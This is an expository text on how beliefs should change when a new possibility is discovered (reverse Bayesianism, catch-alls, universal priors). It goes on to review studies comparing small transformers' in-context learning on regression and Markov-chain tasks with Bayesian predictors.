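Karni and Vierø propose that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should survive the discovery of a new one. If $P$ gives the agent's probabilities before the discovery and $P^{+}$ those after it, then for any two old states $A$ and $B$ with positive probability,

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a mechanic thinks a car won't start because of either a flat battery (A, probability 0.6) or a failed starter motor (B, 0.4). She then thinks of a broken cable (C) and gives it 0.2. Under the rule, A falls to 0.48 and B to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 1.5. If she later rules out the cable, ordinary conditioning returns A and B to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because growing awareness reverses this conditioning step.

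The argument for the rule comes from choices between bets. Before the mechanic thought of the cable, a bet paying \$2 if the battery was flat and a bet paying \$3 if the starter had failed were each worth \$1.20 to her, so she was indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything if the cable is broken. Karni and Vierø assume that discovering a possibility in which two options pay the same gives no reason to change one's preference between them. She should therefore remain indifferent, which requires $2P^{+}(A)=3P^{+}(B)$, so the ratio of $P^{+}(A)$ to $P^{+}(B)$ is still 1.5.

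A refinement leaves the old probabilities unchanged. If the mechanic realizes that a battery can go flat from age or from lights left on, she divides the 0.6 for a flat battery between the two causes, but the rule doesn't determine how much each one gets.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the broken cable, either. Any value of C between 0 and 1 is compatible with the ratio of 1.5. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a gap just as large, because it doesn't specify the prior. They argue that in both cases one can infer the missing numbers from the agent's preferences. The comparison is fair, but it leaves the rule with little predictive power where the new possibility matters most. For the woman with the coins, the rule keeps the odds between the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin at 4,780 to 1. But it allows almost any probability for the two-headed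 coin, and her forecast for the next toss depends mainly on that probability.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a card player whose opponent makes moves that no sensible person would make under the rules the player knows. The player concludes that his opponent is probably irrational. He then discovers that the game has two variants. He doesn't learn the rules of the other variant, but he now thinks it much more likely that his opponent is playing sensibly by them.

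A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the player initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his opponent is irrational, and that an irrational opponent would make the strange move 50 percent of the time and a rational one 1 percent of the time. After the move, the probability that his opponent is irrational rises to 85 percent. The player then learns of the second variant. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his opponent is playing it, and that a rational person playing it would make the move half the time. The probability that his opponent is irrational falls to 18 percent, solely because he has become aware of another possibility.

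The ratio rule still holds here if we apply it to narrower possibilities. Given that the opponent is playing by the familiar rules, the odds of irrationality are unchanged. The odds of the broader proposition, "my opponent is irrational", changed because the player had tacitly assumed those rules when judging it. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, reject the rule for agents who can reflect on their own ignorance, since such agents may take the existence of something they hadn't thought of as evidence about other things.

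Steele and Stefánsson go further and hold that an agent whose awareness grows replaces the old space of possibilities with a new one and may come to understand the old propositions differently. If so, nothing separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it doesn't, and the instruction to change only what one must has no general meaning. They limit the ratio rule to pairs of propositions on which the new ones have no bearing. A pair qualifies if the new propositions exclude both members, or if supposing that one of the new propositions is true would leave the pair's probability ratio unchanged. This restriction excludes the card game, because the second variant favors rationality.

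It fails in a pair of examples from Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. In one, a guest in a flat hears singing from the shower. She thinks only of the landlord and his tenant Bob, and then realizes that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility receives 0.2 in each case, sensible beliefs would be roughly these:

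| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob should remain equally probable, but heads and the lion should not, because a new engraving doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. The other tenant excludes both the landlord and Bob, just as Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps both pairs equally probable and would lower heads to 0.4.

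Mahtani concludes that something other than the agent's conscious probabilities must make the difference, and proposes that people have attitudes toward possibilities they have never considered. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who has often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani explains their different reactions by how each was already disposed to react or to bet.

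This is a problem for the idea of awareness growth as well as for the ratio rule. If the visitor had a probability for the other tenant all along, then ordinary conditioning may explain the whole change, and only her attention grew. Mahtani allows that radically new concepts may be an exception. Her explanation is convincing for the flat and coin examples, where everyone already has the relevant concepts, but much less so for Europeans before the discovery of syphilis.

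### Extending beliefs before conditioning on them

Replying to Mahtani in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises the space of possibilities and then extends her probabilities to the revised space. Roussos takes Mahtani's examples to show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state any rule for the second. This seems right about the ten-pence coin. Once the agent recognizes Stonehenge as a kind of tails, the case is a refinement and heads and tails keep their probabilities of 0.5 each, which resolves the puzzle. But the ratio rule doesn't determine whether she should classify Stonehenge that way.

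Piermont separates extending beliefs from learning something. In his main example, a patient's symptoms have three possible causes, diseases A, B and C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient can't condition on this news, because he had no probability for C2. Piermont has him proceed as if in two steps:

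| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended beliefs | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

The extension must agree with the old probabilities wherever those exist, so C1 and C2 together get 1/4. The second step is ordinary conditioning. Ruling out C2 raises the probabilities of both A and B, and A remains twice as probable as B. If the patient had given C2 four fifths of C's probability, A would have ended at 0.625 instead of 0.571. Piermont's rule allows either result, because the patient's old beliefs don't determine how to divide C's probability between C1 and C2.

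Because an outsider may never see the middle step, Piermont also states the rule in terms of the agent's beliefs before and after learning. Events that had probability zero still have probability zero. If the news leaves an old event intact, that event's probability can't fall relative to that of any other old event, and the ratio between the probabilities of two such intact events stays the same. These conditions are equivalent to the two-step procedure as long as the agent had not already ruled out what she learns. When the space of possibilities doesn't change, they reduce to Bayes' rule.

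The scheme has a limit, which Piermont compares to a paradigm shift. Suppose the patient learns of a blood marker that each of the three diseases might or might not produce. This splits every old possibility, so no disease remains intact. His extended beliefs can link the marker to the diseases in any way, and after learning that he has the marker he can hold almost any opinion about them. The only remaining constraint is that anything he had given zero probability must keep zero probability.

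### Leaving room for the unknown

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a careful agent should never treat a list of hypotheses as complete, and should include a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. If the mechanic had started with 0.54 for the battery, 0.36 for the starter and 0.10 for "something else", she could have taken the broken cable's probability out of the 0.10 and left the other two unchanged. Every expansion would then refine the catch-all. Piermont notes that his theory can represent expansions this way, and that it lets agents reason about their own unawareness.

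Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, but a catch-all doesn't supply one. If the coin's rate is neither 0.3 nor 0.7, the probability of ten heads in a row could be anything from zero to one. If the catch-all starts at 0.10 and the coins share the rest equally, its probability after ten heads could be anything from zero to 89 percent. That uncertainty affects the probability of each coin as well, because all the hypotheses share the denominator of Bayes' rule, but it doesn't affect the odds between the coins.

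Wenmackers and Romeijn accepted this consequence in 2016, in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone formulates a new theory, the catch-all is divided into that theory and a smaller catch-all. A second rule, used alongside Bayes' rule, governs this step and preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities. Evidence already collected can then count in favor of the new theory. The agent can still make definite comparisons among the theories she has, but she no longer assigns them definite absolute probabilities.

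In some settings one can do better. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an agent who samples objects one at a time and doesn't know in advance what kinds exist. She can't assign a probability to an animal she has never heard of, but she can assign one to "a species I haven't seen yet". After $T$ samples, of which $n_j$ belonged to species $j$, and with $k$ species seen so far, Schipper's main rule is

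$$P(\text{new species})=\frac{\alpha k+\theta}{T+\theta},\qquad P(\text{species } j)=\frac{n_j-\alpha}{T+\theta}$$

where $\theta$ raises the initial expectation of novelty and $\alpha$ determines how much past novelty makes her expect more. With $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, a rule that De Morgan proposed in 1838, someone who has seen three finches and one heron gives a new species 1/5, finches 3/5 and herons 1/5. If the next bird is an owl, the chances become 3/6 for finches and 1/6 each for herons, owls and something new. The ratio of finches to herons is still three to one, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, and it also supplies the number that Karni and Vierø left open.

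Yet this agent only conditions on what she observes. Her probabilities cover patterns such as "the fifth bird is unlike the first four", which were in her hypothesis space from the start. Described abstractly enough, that space stays the same as her vocabulary grows. The method requires every sample to be drawn in the same way, which is reasonable for birds but much less so for scientific theories.

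Other formal work gives agents explicit beliefs about their own ignorance. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, give the example of a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of treatments she has never heard of. Their logic also allows an agent to be unsure whether she is unaware of anything. Halpern and Piermont represent unknown facts by "shadow propositions", placeholders that the agent can later identify with whatever she discovers. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to agents who expect discoveries they cannot yet describe.

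In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. Many philosophers think it does because they regard catch-alls as defective, but de Canson holds that their argument fails. On this view, awareness growth is always refinement, an increase in a person's "capacity of discernment". The woman with the coins would always have had a region of possibilities that she couldn't tell apart, and the two-headed coin was in it. This description is attractive for someone who knew her list might be incomplete, but it is harder to apply to someone who gave the two listed coins a total probability of exactly 1, because the region then had no probability to divide.

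### A space wide enough for everything

If a catch-all can hold everything unknown, one might go further and list every hypothesis in advance. One obstacle was a proof, widely accepted by economists, that an ordinary fixed space of states can't represent unawareness. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) show that the proof assumes certain principles about awareness hold even in states that serve only to describe the agent's beliefs. They also distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had all the concepts he needed to think of the dog that did nothing in the night, but he hadn't attended to it. Fritz and Lederman see no reason why a fixed space couldn't represent two of these notions, but they doubt that it can represent all three.

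Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, is the best-known attempt at a complete list of hypotheses. It gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, roughly $2^{-K}$ for a hypothesis whose shortest program is $K$ bits long. If the true source is computable, it is already in the support, so the agent never needs to add it to the list. The bound on the mixture's total extra log loss is then $K\ln 2$, or about 69 nats for a hypothesis with a 100-bit program.

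No program can calculate the universal prior, however, and an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that every predictor a computer can run leaves out some computable hypothesis. Given such a predictor, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence, so the sequence is a computable hypothesis, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it.

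The weights also depend on the programming language. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but after ten coin tosses it can determine the conclusion. Any real agent only approximates the ideal of the wide space, because it examines only a few programs at a time. It must sometimes add a program it hadn't examined before, so it still needs a rule for how new hypotheses enter.

With a wide hypothesis space, there is no real difference between growing awareness and ordinary updating unless the prior probabilities are fixed in advance, because any surprising idea could have had a tiny prior all along.

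### Telling growth from updating

For awareness to grow, the new possibility must have been absent before. Absence differs from disbelief, and the difference shows up in bets. Someone who is certain that a coin doesn't have two heads will stake a lot on its having a tail. Under an earlier definition that Schipper describes as his own, an agent is unaware of an event if neither the event nor its opposite affects her choices. This is hard to test, both because offering someone a bet on a two-headed coin makes her think of one and because, by Mahtani's argument, a possibility can be missing from conscious thought and still affect what a person would do.

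A second mark of growing awareness is a change of belief that conditioning on the old space could not produce. Many large shifts don't qualify, because on a finite list, some possible evidence can account for any shift among hypotheses that already had positive probability. If the mechanic goes from 0.6 for a flat battery and 0.4 for a failed starter to 0.3 and 0.7, evidence 3.5 times as probable under a failed starter as under a flat battery would account for the shift. The mark is decisive only if a hypothesis rises from zero, or if we know what evidence the agent had and how probable it was under each old hypothesis. A forecast of 0.92 for heads from the agent with two coins would qualify only if we could show that her old space contained no other hypotheses.

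A third mark concerns averages over time. An agent who plans to condition can't expect her beliefs to drift in a particular direction:

$$P(A)=\sum_e P(e)\,P(A\mid e)$$

The sum runs over everything she might observe. The agent with two coins gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.5. The next toss will change that to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance, so the average is still 0.5. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. Expansion breaks this property most visibly when the agent was certain. The mechanic gave "battery or starter" a probability of 1, so no evidence she foresaw could lower it, yet it fell to 0.8 when she thought of the cable.

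Refinement can pass this test, as it does with the ten-pence coin, where the probability of heads stays at 0.5. An agent who forgets or calculates badly can fail it without having thought of anything new. A failure therefore indicates growing awareness only when the changed beliefs also involve a possibility that the agent's earlier beliefs did not include.

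## Computing the Bayesian prediction and comparing a model with it

Nobody can list the hypotheses that a large language model starts with, but researchers can train a small transformer on tasks they have generated themselves, and then calculate what a Bayesian with those tasks as the prior would predict. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose a family of tasks, such as linear functions with noisy outputs.
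2. Choose the training task distribution, which serves as the prior.
3. Derive the posterior predictive for that prior, or at least its mean.
4. Train the transformer on prompts made of new examples, without revealing which task produced them.
5. Give the transformer and the formula the same new prompts, and compare their predictions after no examples, one example, two examples, and so on up to the longest prompt.

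The last step compares predictions because two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on most prompts.

### Two predictors for linear regression

In linear regression, a task is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers. Each example has an input $x$, also a vector of $D$ numbers, and an output $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) mostly use $D=8$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and prompts of up to 16 examples. They draw $M$ task vectors once from a standard normal distribution and train only on those tasks.

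Because training minimizes squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean of $y$, which is $\hat w\cdot x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of the task vector. Each of the $M$ training vectors starts with probability $1/M$. Under vector $w^{(i)}$, an output $y_j$ has a probability density proportional to $\exp\!\big(-(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$. Multiplying these densities over the examples and dividing by their total gives each vector's posterior probability $p_i$:

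$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w^{(l)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}$$

This is the memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). Its estimate is a weighted average of the training vectors, with the most weight on those that fit the examples best.

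The generalizing predictor takes as its prior the whole normal distribution from which the $M$ vectors came. The prior density of $w$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^2/2)$. Multiplying it by the likelihood and taking logarithms shows that the posterior is highest where

$$\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

is lowest. This posterior is itself a normal distribution, so its mean is also its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

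$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the outputs. Statisticians call this ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Here the penalty equals the noise variance. If the prior has variance $\tau^2$ instead of 1, the penalty becomes $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so noisier data or a narrower prior pull the estimate harder toward zero.

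### An example with two training tasks

Suppose that $D=1$, the only training tasks are $w=+1$ and $w=-1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt contains one example, with $x=1$ and $y=0.4$. The output is 0.6 away from what $w=+1$ predicts and 1.4 away from what $w=-1$ predicts, so the likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-0.72}=0.487$ and $e^{-3.92}=0.020$. The posterior probabilities are 0.96 and 0.04, and the memorizing estimate is $0.96-0.04=0.92$. The ridge estimate is $0.4/(1+0.25)=0.32$.

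If the same example keeps recurring, the estimates develop as follows:

| Times seen | Odds for $w=+1$ over $w=-1$ | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 600 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 360,000 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | over $10^{22}$ to 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The generalizing estimate starts out too low and approaches 0.4. The memorizing estimate can't settle on 0.4, because 0.4 is outside the support of its prior and more evidence moves it toward $+1$. It can still pass through 0.4, since a single output of about 0.106 would leave the odds at 7 to 3 in favor of $+1$, and the weighted average of $+1$ and $-1$ would then be 0.4. Predictions that stay between the training tasks as examples accumulate are therefore evidence of a wider prior, but a single such prediction is not.

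### Linear regression in trained transformers

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on noiseless linear functions of 20 variables. Each of the 32 million training prompts had a new weight vector. Without noise, the generalizing predictor becomes ordinary least squares, which chooses the shortest vector that fits the examples and is exactly right from 20 examples on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

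Memorizing the training vectors can't explain this accuracy, since even the best of the 32 million would have left an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors had a similar error to the original, although the best of those vectors would have left an error of about 0.5. That transformer did not behave like the memorizing predictor for its own training tasks, and Raventós and colleagues later found that transformers start to depart from this predictor above a certain number of training tasks.

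Garg and colleagues also tested the trained network on prompts with noise added to the outputs. Its error still tracked that of least squares, including a surge near 20 examples, although ridge regression would have done better. Ridge regression becomes least squares as the assumed noise shrinks to zero, so the network behaved roughly like Bayesian inference with a prior that assumes no noise.

The network's behavior on rescaled inputs is harder to reconcile with a Bayesian formula. Least squares makes no error after 40 noiseless examples, whatever the size of the inputs. The network's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 when the inputs were three times their usual size, and to 0.30 when they were a third of their usual size. Tripling the weight vector instead raised the error only to 0.028. The network had apparently learned an approximation to the formula that works for inputs of roughly the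 size used in training, and low training loss can guarantee little more than that.

Least squares has no adjustable penalty, so a match with it is weak evidence that a network has learned the prior. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test by varying the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. They trained transformers on functions of eight variables and compared the predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties. In every setting, the penalty that best fitted the transformer was the Bayesian one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This is better evidence than low error, because a network that had learned only a general-purpose regression method would not be expected to match its penalty to the variances.

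"What learning algorithm is in-context learning? Investigations with linear models" measured agreement between two predictors by the squared difference between their outputs. It also fitted a linear function to each predictor's outputs on additional inputs and compared the resulting weights. On noiseless data, its 16-layer transformer differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit perfectly, so a predictor's choice among them reveals its prior. The transformer chose the function with the shortest weight vector, as a Bayesian with a normal prior centered on zero would.

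Smaller networks did not match the Bayesian prediction. On the same noiseless problem, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression with a positive penalty, which is wrong when there is no noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, but the fit was poor. A candidate can rank first without fitting well, so the size of the remaining difference matters as well as the ranking.

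### Sequences with shared structure

Regression examples are exchangeable and their outputs are numbers, while a language model predicts discrete tokens that depend on earlier ones. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) applies the method to a case closer to language modeling. Most of its sources are Markov chains, in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. Each training sequence comes from a chain with newly drawn probabilities, so a transformer can learn only what the chains have in common.

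The sources differ in what the chains share:

- In the known-encoding source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values evolve independently. A predictor that knows this has to learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table.
- In the hidden-encoding source, 16 tokens stand for pairs in the same way, but the assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence.
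- In the shared-base source, some tokens are more common than others whatever came before, so seeing what follows one token helps to predict what follows another.

Feder and Urbanke compare each transformer with "informed Bayes", the posterior predictive of a Bayesian who knows the family of sources and the prior but not the probabilities that generated the current sequence. A predictor's regret is its average extra log loss, in bits, relative to a predictor that knows those probabilities. The gap between a transformer and informed Bayes is the transformer's regret minus that of informed Bayes. On sequences drawn from the training prior, this gap is the Kullback–Leibler part of the log loss, so it compares entire predictive distributions.

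| Source | Layers | Largest gap (bits per token) | Gap after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 2 | 0.124, after 32 tokens | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Known encoding | 4 | 0.044 and 0.049, after 16 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Hidden encoding | 2 | 0.13 in both runs, after 256 | 0.105 and 0.096 |
| Hidden encoding | 8 | 0.025 and 0.022, after 256 | 0.0024 and 0.0018 |
| Shared base | 8 | 0.007 and 0.005, within 64 | 0.001 to 0.004 |

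The most impressive match is on the hidden encoding, where the eight-layer transformers end up within 0.003 bits of informed Bayes. Informed Bayes sums over 259,459,200 possible encodings, which no network of this size could enumerate. The two-layer transformers ended with regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 of a Bayesian who ignores the pairs and far from the 0.038 of informed Bayes. The paper's abstract gives gaps below 0.01 bits for the largest models. For the hidden encoding, that holds at the end of the sequence but not after 256 tokens, when the evidence has narrowed down the possible encodings but not yet identified the right one.

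One test measured the benefit of a learned prior by training one transformer on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of heads and another on coins of every bias. On the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference was 2.290 bits for Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors.

Feder and Urbanke also used the Bayesian predictor to forecast how transformers would fail on sources outside the training family. They shuffled the token labels of the known-encoding source, so that the pairs the transformer had learned no longer evolved independently. They calculated that informed Bayes would lose 2.237 bits per token in the long run. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes was losing 2.299 bits per token and the two-layer transformer was losing 2.309.

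The coin transformer parallels the regression example even more closely. Feder and Urbanke tested the transformer trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins on a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. After 256 tosses, the exact Bayesian regret is 0.151 bits, the same as always predicting 0.2. The transformer's regret was 0.130 bits. A constant prediction of about 0.21 would have the same regret, so the network's predictions had hardly moved toward 0.4. The transformer trained on every bias had a regret of only 0.003 bits on the same tosses.

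The small difference from 0.151 isn't good evidence that the network had acquired a new hypothesis. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads typically gives about 102 heads in 256 tosses, whereas a 0.2 coin gives about 51, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The network would almost never have seen a sequence like the first in training, so training had not corrected its predictions on such sequences. The transformer differed more from the Bayesian prediction when the coin changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. At one point its loss was 0.17 bits per toss lower than that of the Bayesian prediction, in which the old tosses were still offsetting the new ones. The Bayesian prediction therefore matches this transformer's errors well when an unfamiliar coin stays the same, but much less closely when the coin changes.

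### How a match can mislead

Short prompts can fail to distinguish a Bayesian model from a non-Bayesian one. Feder and Urbanke also trained transformers on a mixture of three source families, and report gaps of 0.005 and 0.003 bits for the four-layer models after four tokens. But they calculate that the first four predictions supply only 0.18 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the family, so a transformer that had not identified it could also come close to the Bayesian prediction at that point. Long prompts can hide differences too. The two-layer model for the known encoding nearly matches the Bayesian prediction after 1,024 tokens, but its gap was more than ten times larger after 32. An average over all context lengths, such as the one Raventós and colleagues use to summarize agreement, can conceal either problem.

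Squared error tests only the mean of the predictive distribution. In the example with two training tasks, before any examples are given, the memorizing predictor's distribution for the output at $x=1$ has peaks near $+1$ and $-1$, while the generalizing predictor's peaks near 0. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1.25. A transformer that outputs a single number would output 0 in either case, so its output couldn't show which predictor it matches better. Log loss on tokens can distinguish them because it depends on the whole distribution.

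Rival predictors may also give the same predictions on every prompt in the test. Feder and Urbanke changed one or both of the transition tables mid-sequence. Informed Bayes implies that two changes add twice as much loss as one. Doubling gave 0.345 bits, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. But they point out that any predictor that treats the two parts separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling.

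Long prompts clearly separate the memorizing and generalizing predictors only when the task is missing from training. If the prompt comes from the training task $w=+1$ and every output is exactly 1, the memorizing estimate is 0.999 after one example and the generalizing estimate is 0.80. After 16 examples they are 1.00 and 0.98, and a small approximation error in the transformer could hide that difference. If the task is missing from training and every output is 0.4, the estimates after 16 examples are 1.00 and 0.39.

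## Testing a model on tasks missing from its training

A task missing from training can differ slightly or greatly from the training tasks. For a network trained on linear regression, a new weight vector from the training distribution is a small change. A vector from a region that training left out is a larger change, and a sine wave is larger still because it isn't a linear function. Transformers often handle new vectors from the training distribution and sometimes handle vectors from new regions, but they have done badly on new kinds of function.

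### New tasks from the same family

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct training vectors, $M$, which they call the task diversity, to find out how many a network needs before it can handle new ones.

The main network was a transformer with 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, the vectors that represent each input inside the network. It trained for 500,000 steps on 128 million prompts, each an eight-dimensional regression problem with up to 16 examples. Each prompt had new inputs and noise but drew its task vector from a fixed set. Each vector appeared about 2 million times when the set contained 64 vectors, and about 3,900 times when it contained 32,768.

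With up to about $2^6$ (64) training vectors, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor. It was nearly as accurate as possible on its training tasks and much less accurate than ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, on new ones. With more training vectors, it behaved more like ridge regression on both kinds of task. This made it more accurate on new tasks but somewhat less accurate on the training tasks, where no predictor is more accurate than the memorizing one.

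A set of 32,768 training vectors is sparse in eight dimensions, so a new vector usually has no close match among them. The nearest is typically about one unit away, and two random vectors are only about four units apart. Even with this many training vectors, the memorizing predictor did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while the network did about as well as ridge regression.

### The task-diversity threshold

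The network's error changed gradually as $M$ grew, so the error alone doesn't mark a threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by varying the amount of training at each $M$. They kept the number of steps the same and raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra training moved the network away from ridge regression, as one would expect, since the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead. They expect the change to become abrupt as training on each task grows without limit.

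They also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks. They took a pair of training vectors and moved from one to the other in small steps, rescaling each intermediate vector to the average length of the pair. The path starts and ends at training tasks, and its middle is far from any of them. Without the rescaling, the midpoint would also differ from the training tasks in length, usually being about 30 percent too short.

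| Training tasks | Network's error in the middle of the path |
|---|---|
| $2^5$ | as high as the memorizing predictor's |
| $2^{10}$ | below the memorizing predictor's, above ridge regression's |
| $2^{15}$ | as low as ridge regression's |

A network that stored its training vectors only roughly might also do fairly well on tasks that lie between them. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still beat this blurred predictor, so imprecise memory doesn't explain its success.

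The threshold rose from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, more slowly than the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, lowered the threshold but made predictions above it less like those of ridge regression. Widening the embeddings from 128 to 1,024 dimensions had no visible effect on the threshold. If the network generalized only because it had no room to store the training vectors, a wider network should have needed more vectors before it generalized. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training itself favors the generalizing solution even without explicit weight decay, though they leave open whether other ways of enlarging the network would matter.

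### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training task distribution. This departure is striking because training rewards matching exactly that predictor. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, under a normal prior, so the network may simply have acquired a wider prior, though that explanation needs its own test.

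The result rules out the simplest version of a closed hypothesis space, one that contains only the training tasks. It doesn't show that the space grew while the network processed a prompt. The number of training tasks affected the weights that training produced, and the network then used those same fixed weights on both old and new tasks.

### Generalization that training later removes

*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) repeats the regression experiment and tracks each network's error on new tasks throughout training.

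| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never becomes low | memorizing |
| 16 to 64 | improves somewhat | memorizing |
| 128 to 2,048 | falls to the level of ridge regression, then rises | neither |
| 4,096 or more | becomes low and stays low | generalizing |

The networks in the third row learned to handle new tasks, then lost the ability as training on the old ones continued. Panwar and colleagues call this forgetting. It was worse in higher dimensions and persisted when they changed the training settings.

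Their last row begins at $2^{12}$ tasks, well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Raventós and colleagues could still push a network toward the memorizing predictor between $2^{12}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks by training it on more data. Some of the networks that seemed to generalize permanently might have moved toward memorizing if training had continued.

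Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, argue that forgetting is the normal outcome. They study artificial documents that each have one of $M$ topics. A topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the $K$ words of a vocabulary, and each of a document's $T$ words is an independent draw from those probabilities. The memorizing predictor knows the $M$ topics and infers which one it is reading. The generalizing predictor ignores them and gives a word that has occurred $c$ times among the first $t$ words a probability of

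$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}$$

For $K=2$, this is the rule $(h+1)/(t+2)$ for a coin of unknown bias.

To use the memorizing predictor, a learner has to estimate $M(K-1)$ probabilities. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the best possible learner, after training on $N$ documents, has an average extra loss of about

$$\frac{M(K-1)}{2NT}$$

compared with a predictor that knows the topics exactly. The extra loss therefore becomes small once the $NT$ training words far outnumber the $MK$ entries in the table of topics. The generalizing rule is much simpler, since it is one of the linear maps from word counts to predictions, and such a map has only $K^2$ parameters however many topics there are. When there are many topics, a learner should thus find the generalizing rule first and replace it with the memorizing predictor as the data grow.

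In one series of experiments on small transformers, with 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the loss on new topics fell at first and then rose as the network learned the training topics. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the losses for different vocabularies and numbers of topics against $NT/(MK)$, the curves nearly coincided. They conclude that the network must eventually lose its general ability as the training data grows, unless something limits the network or its training.

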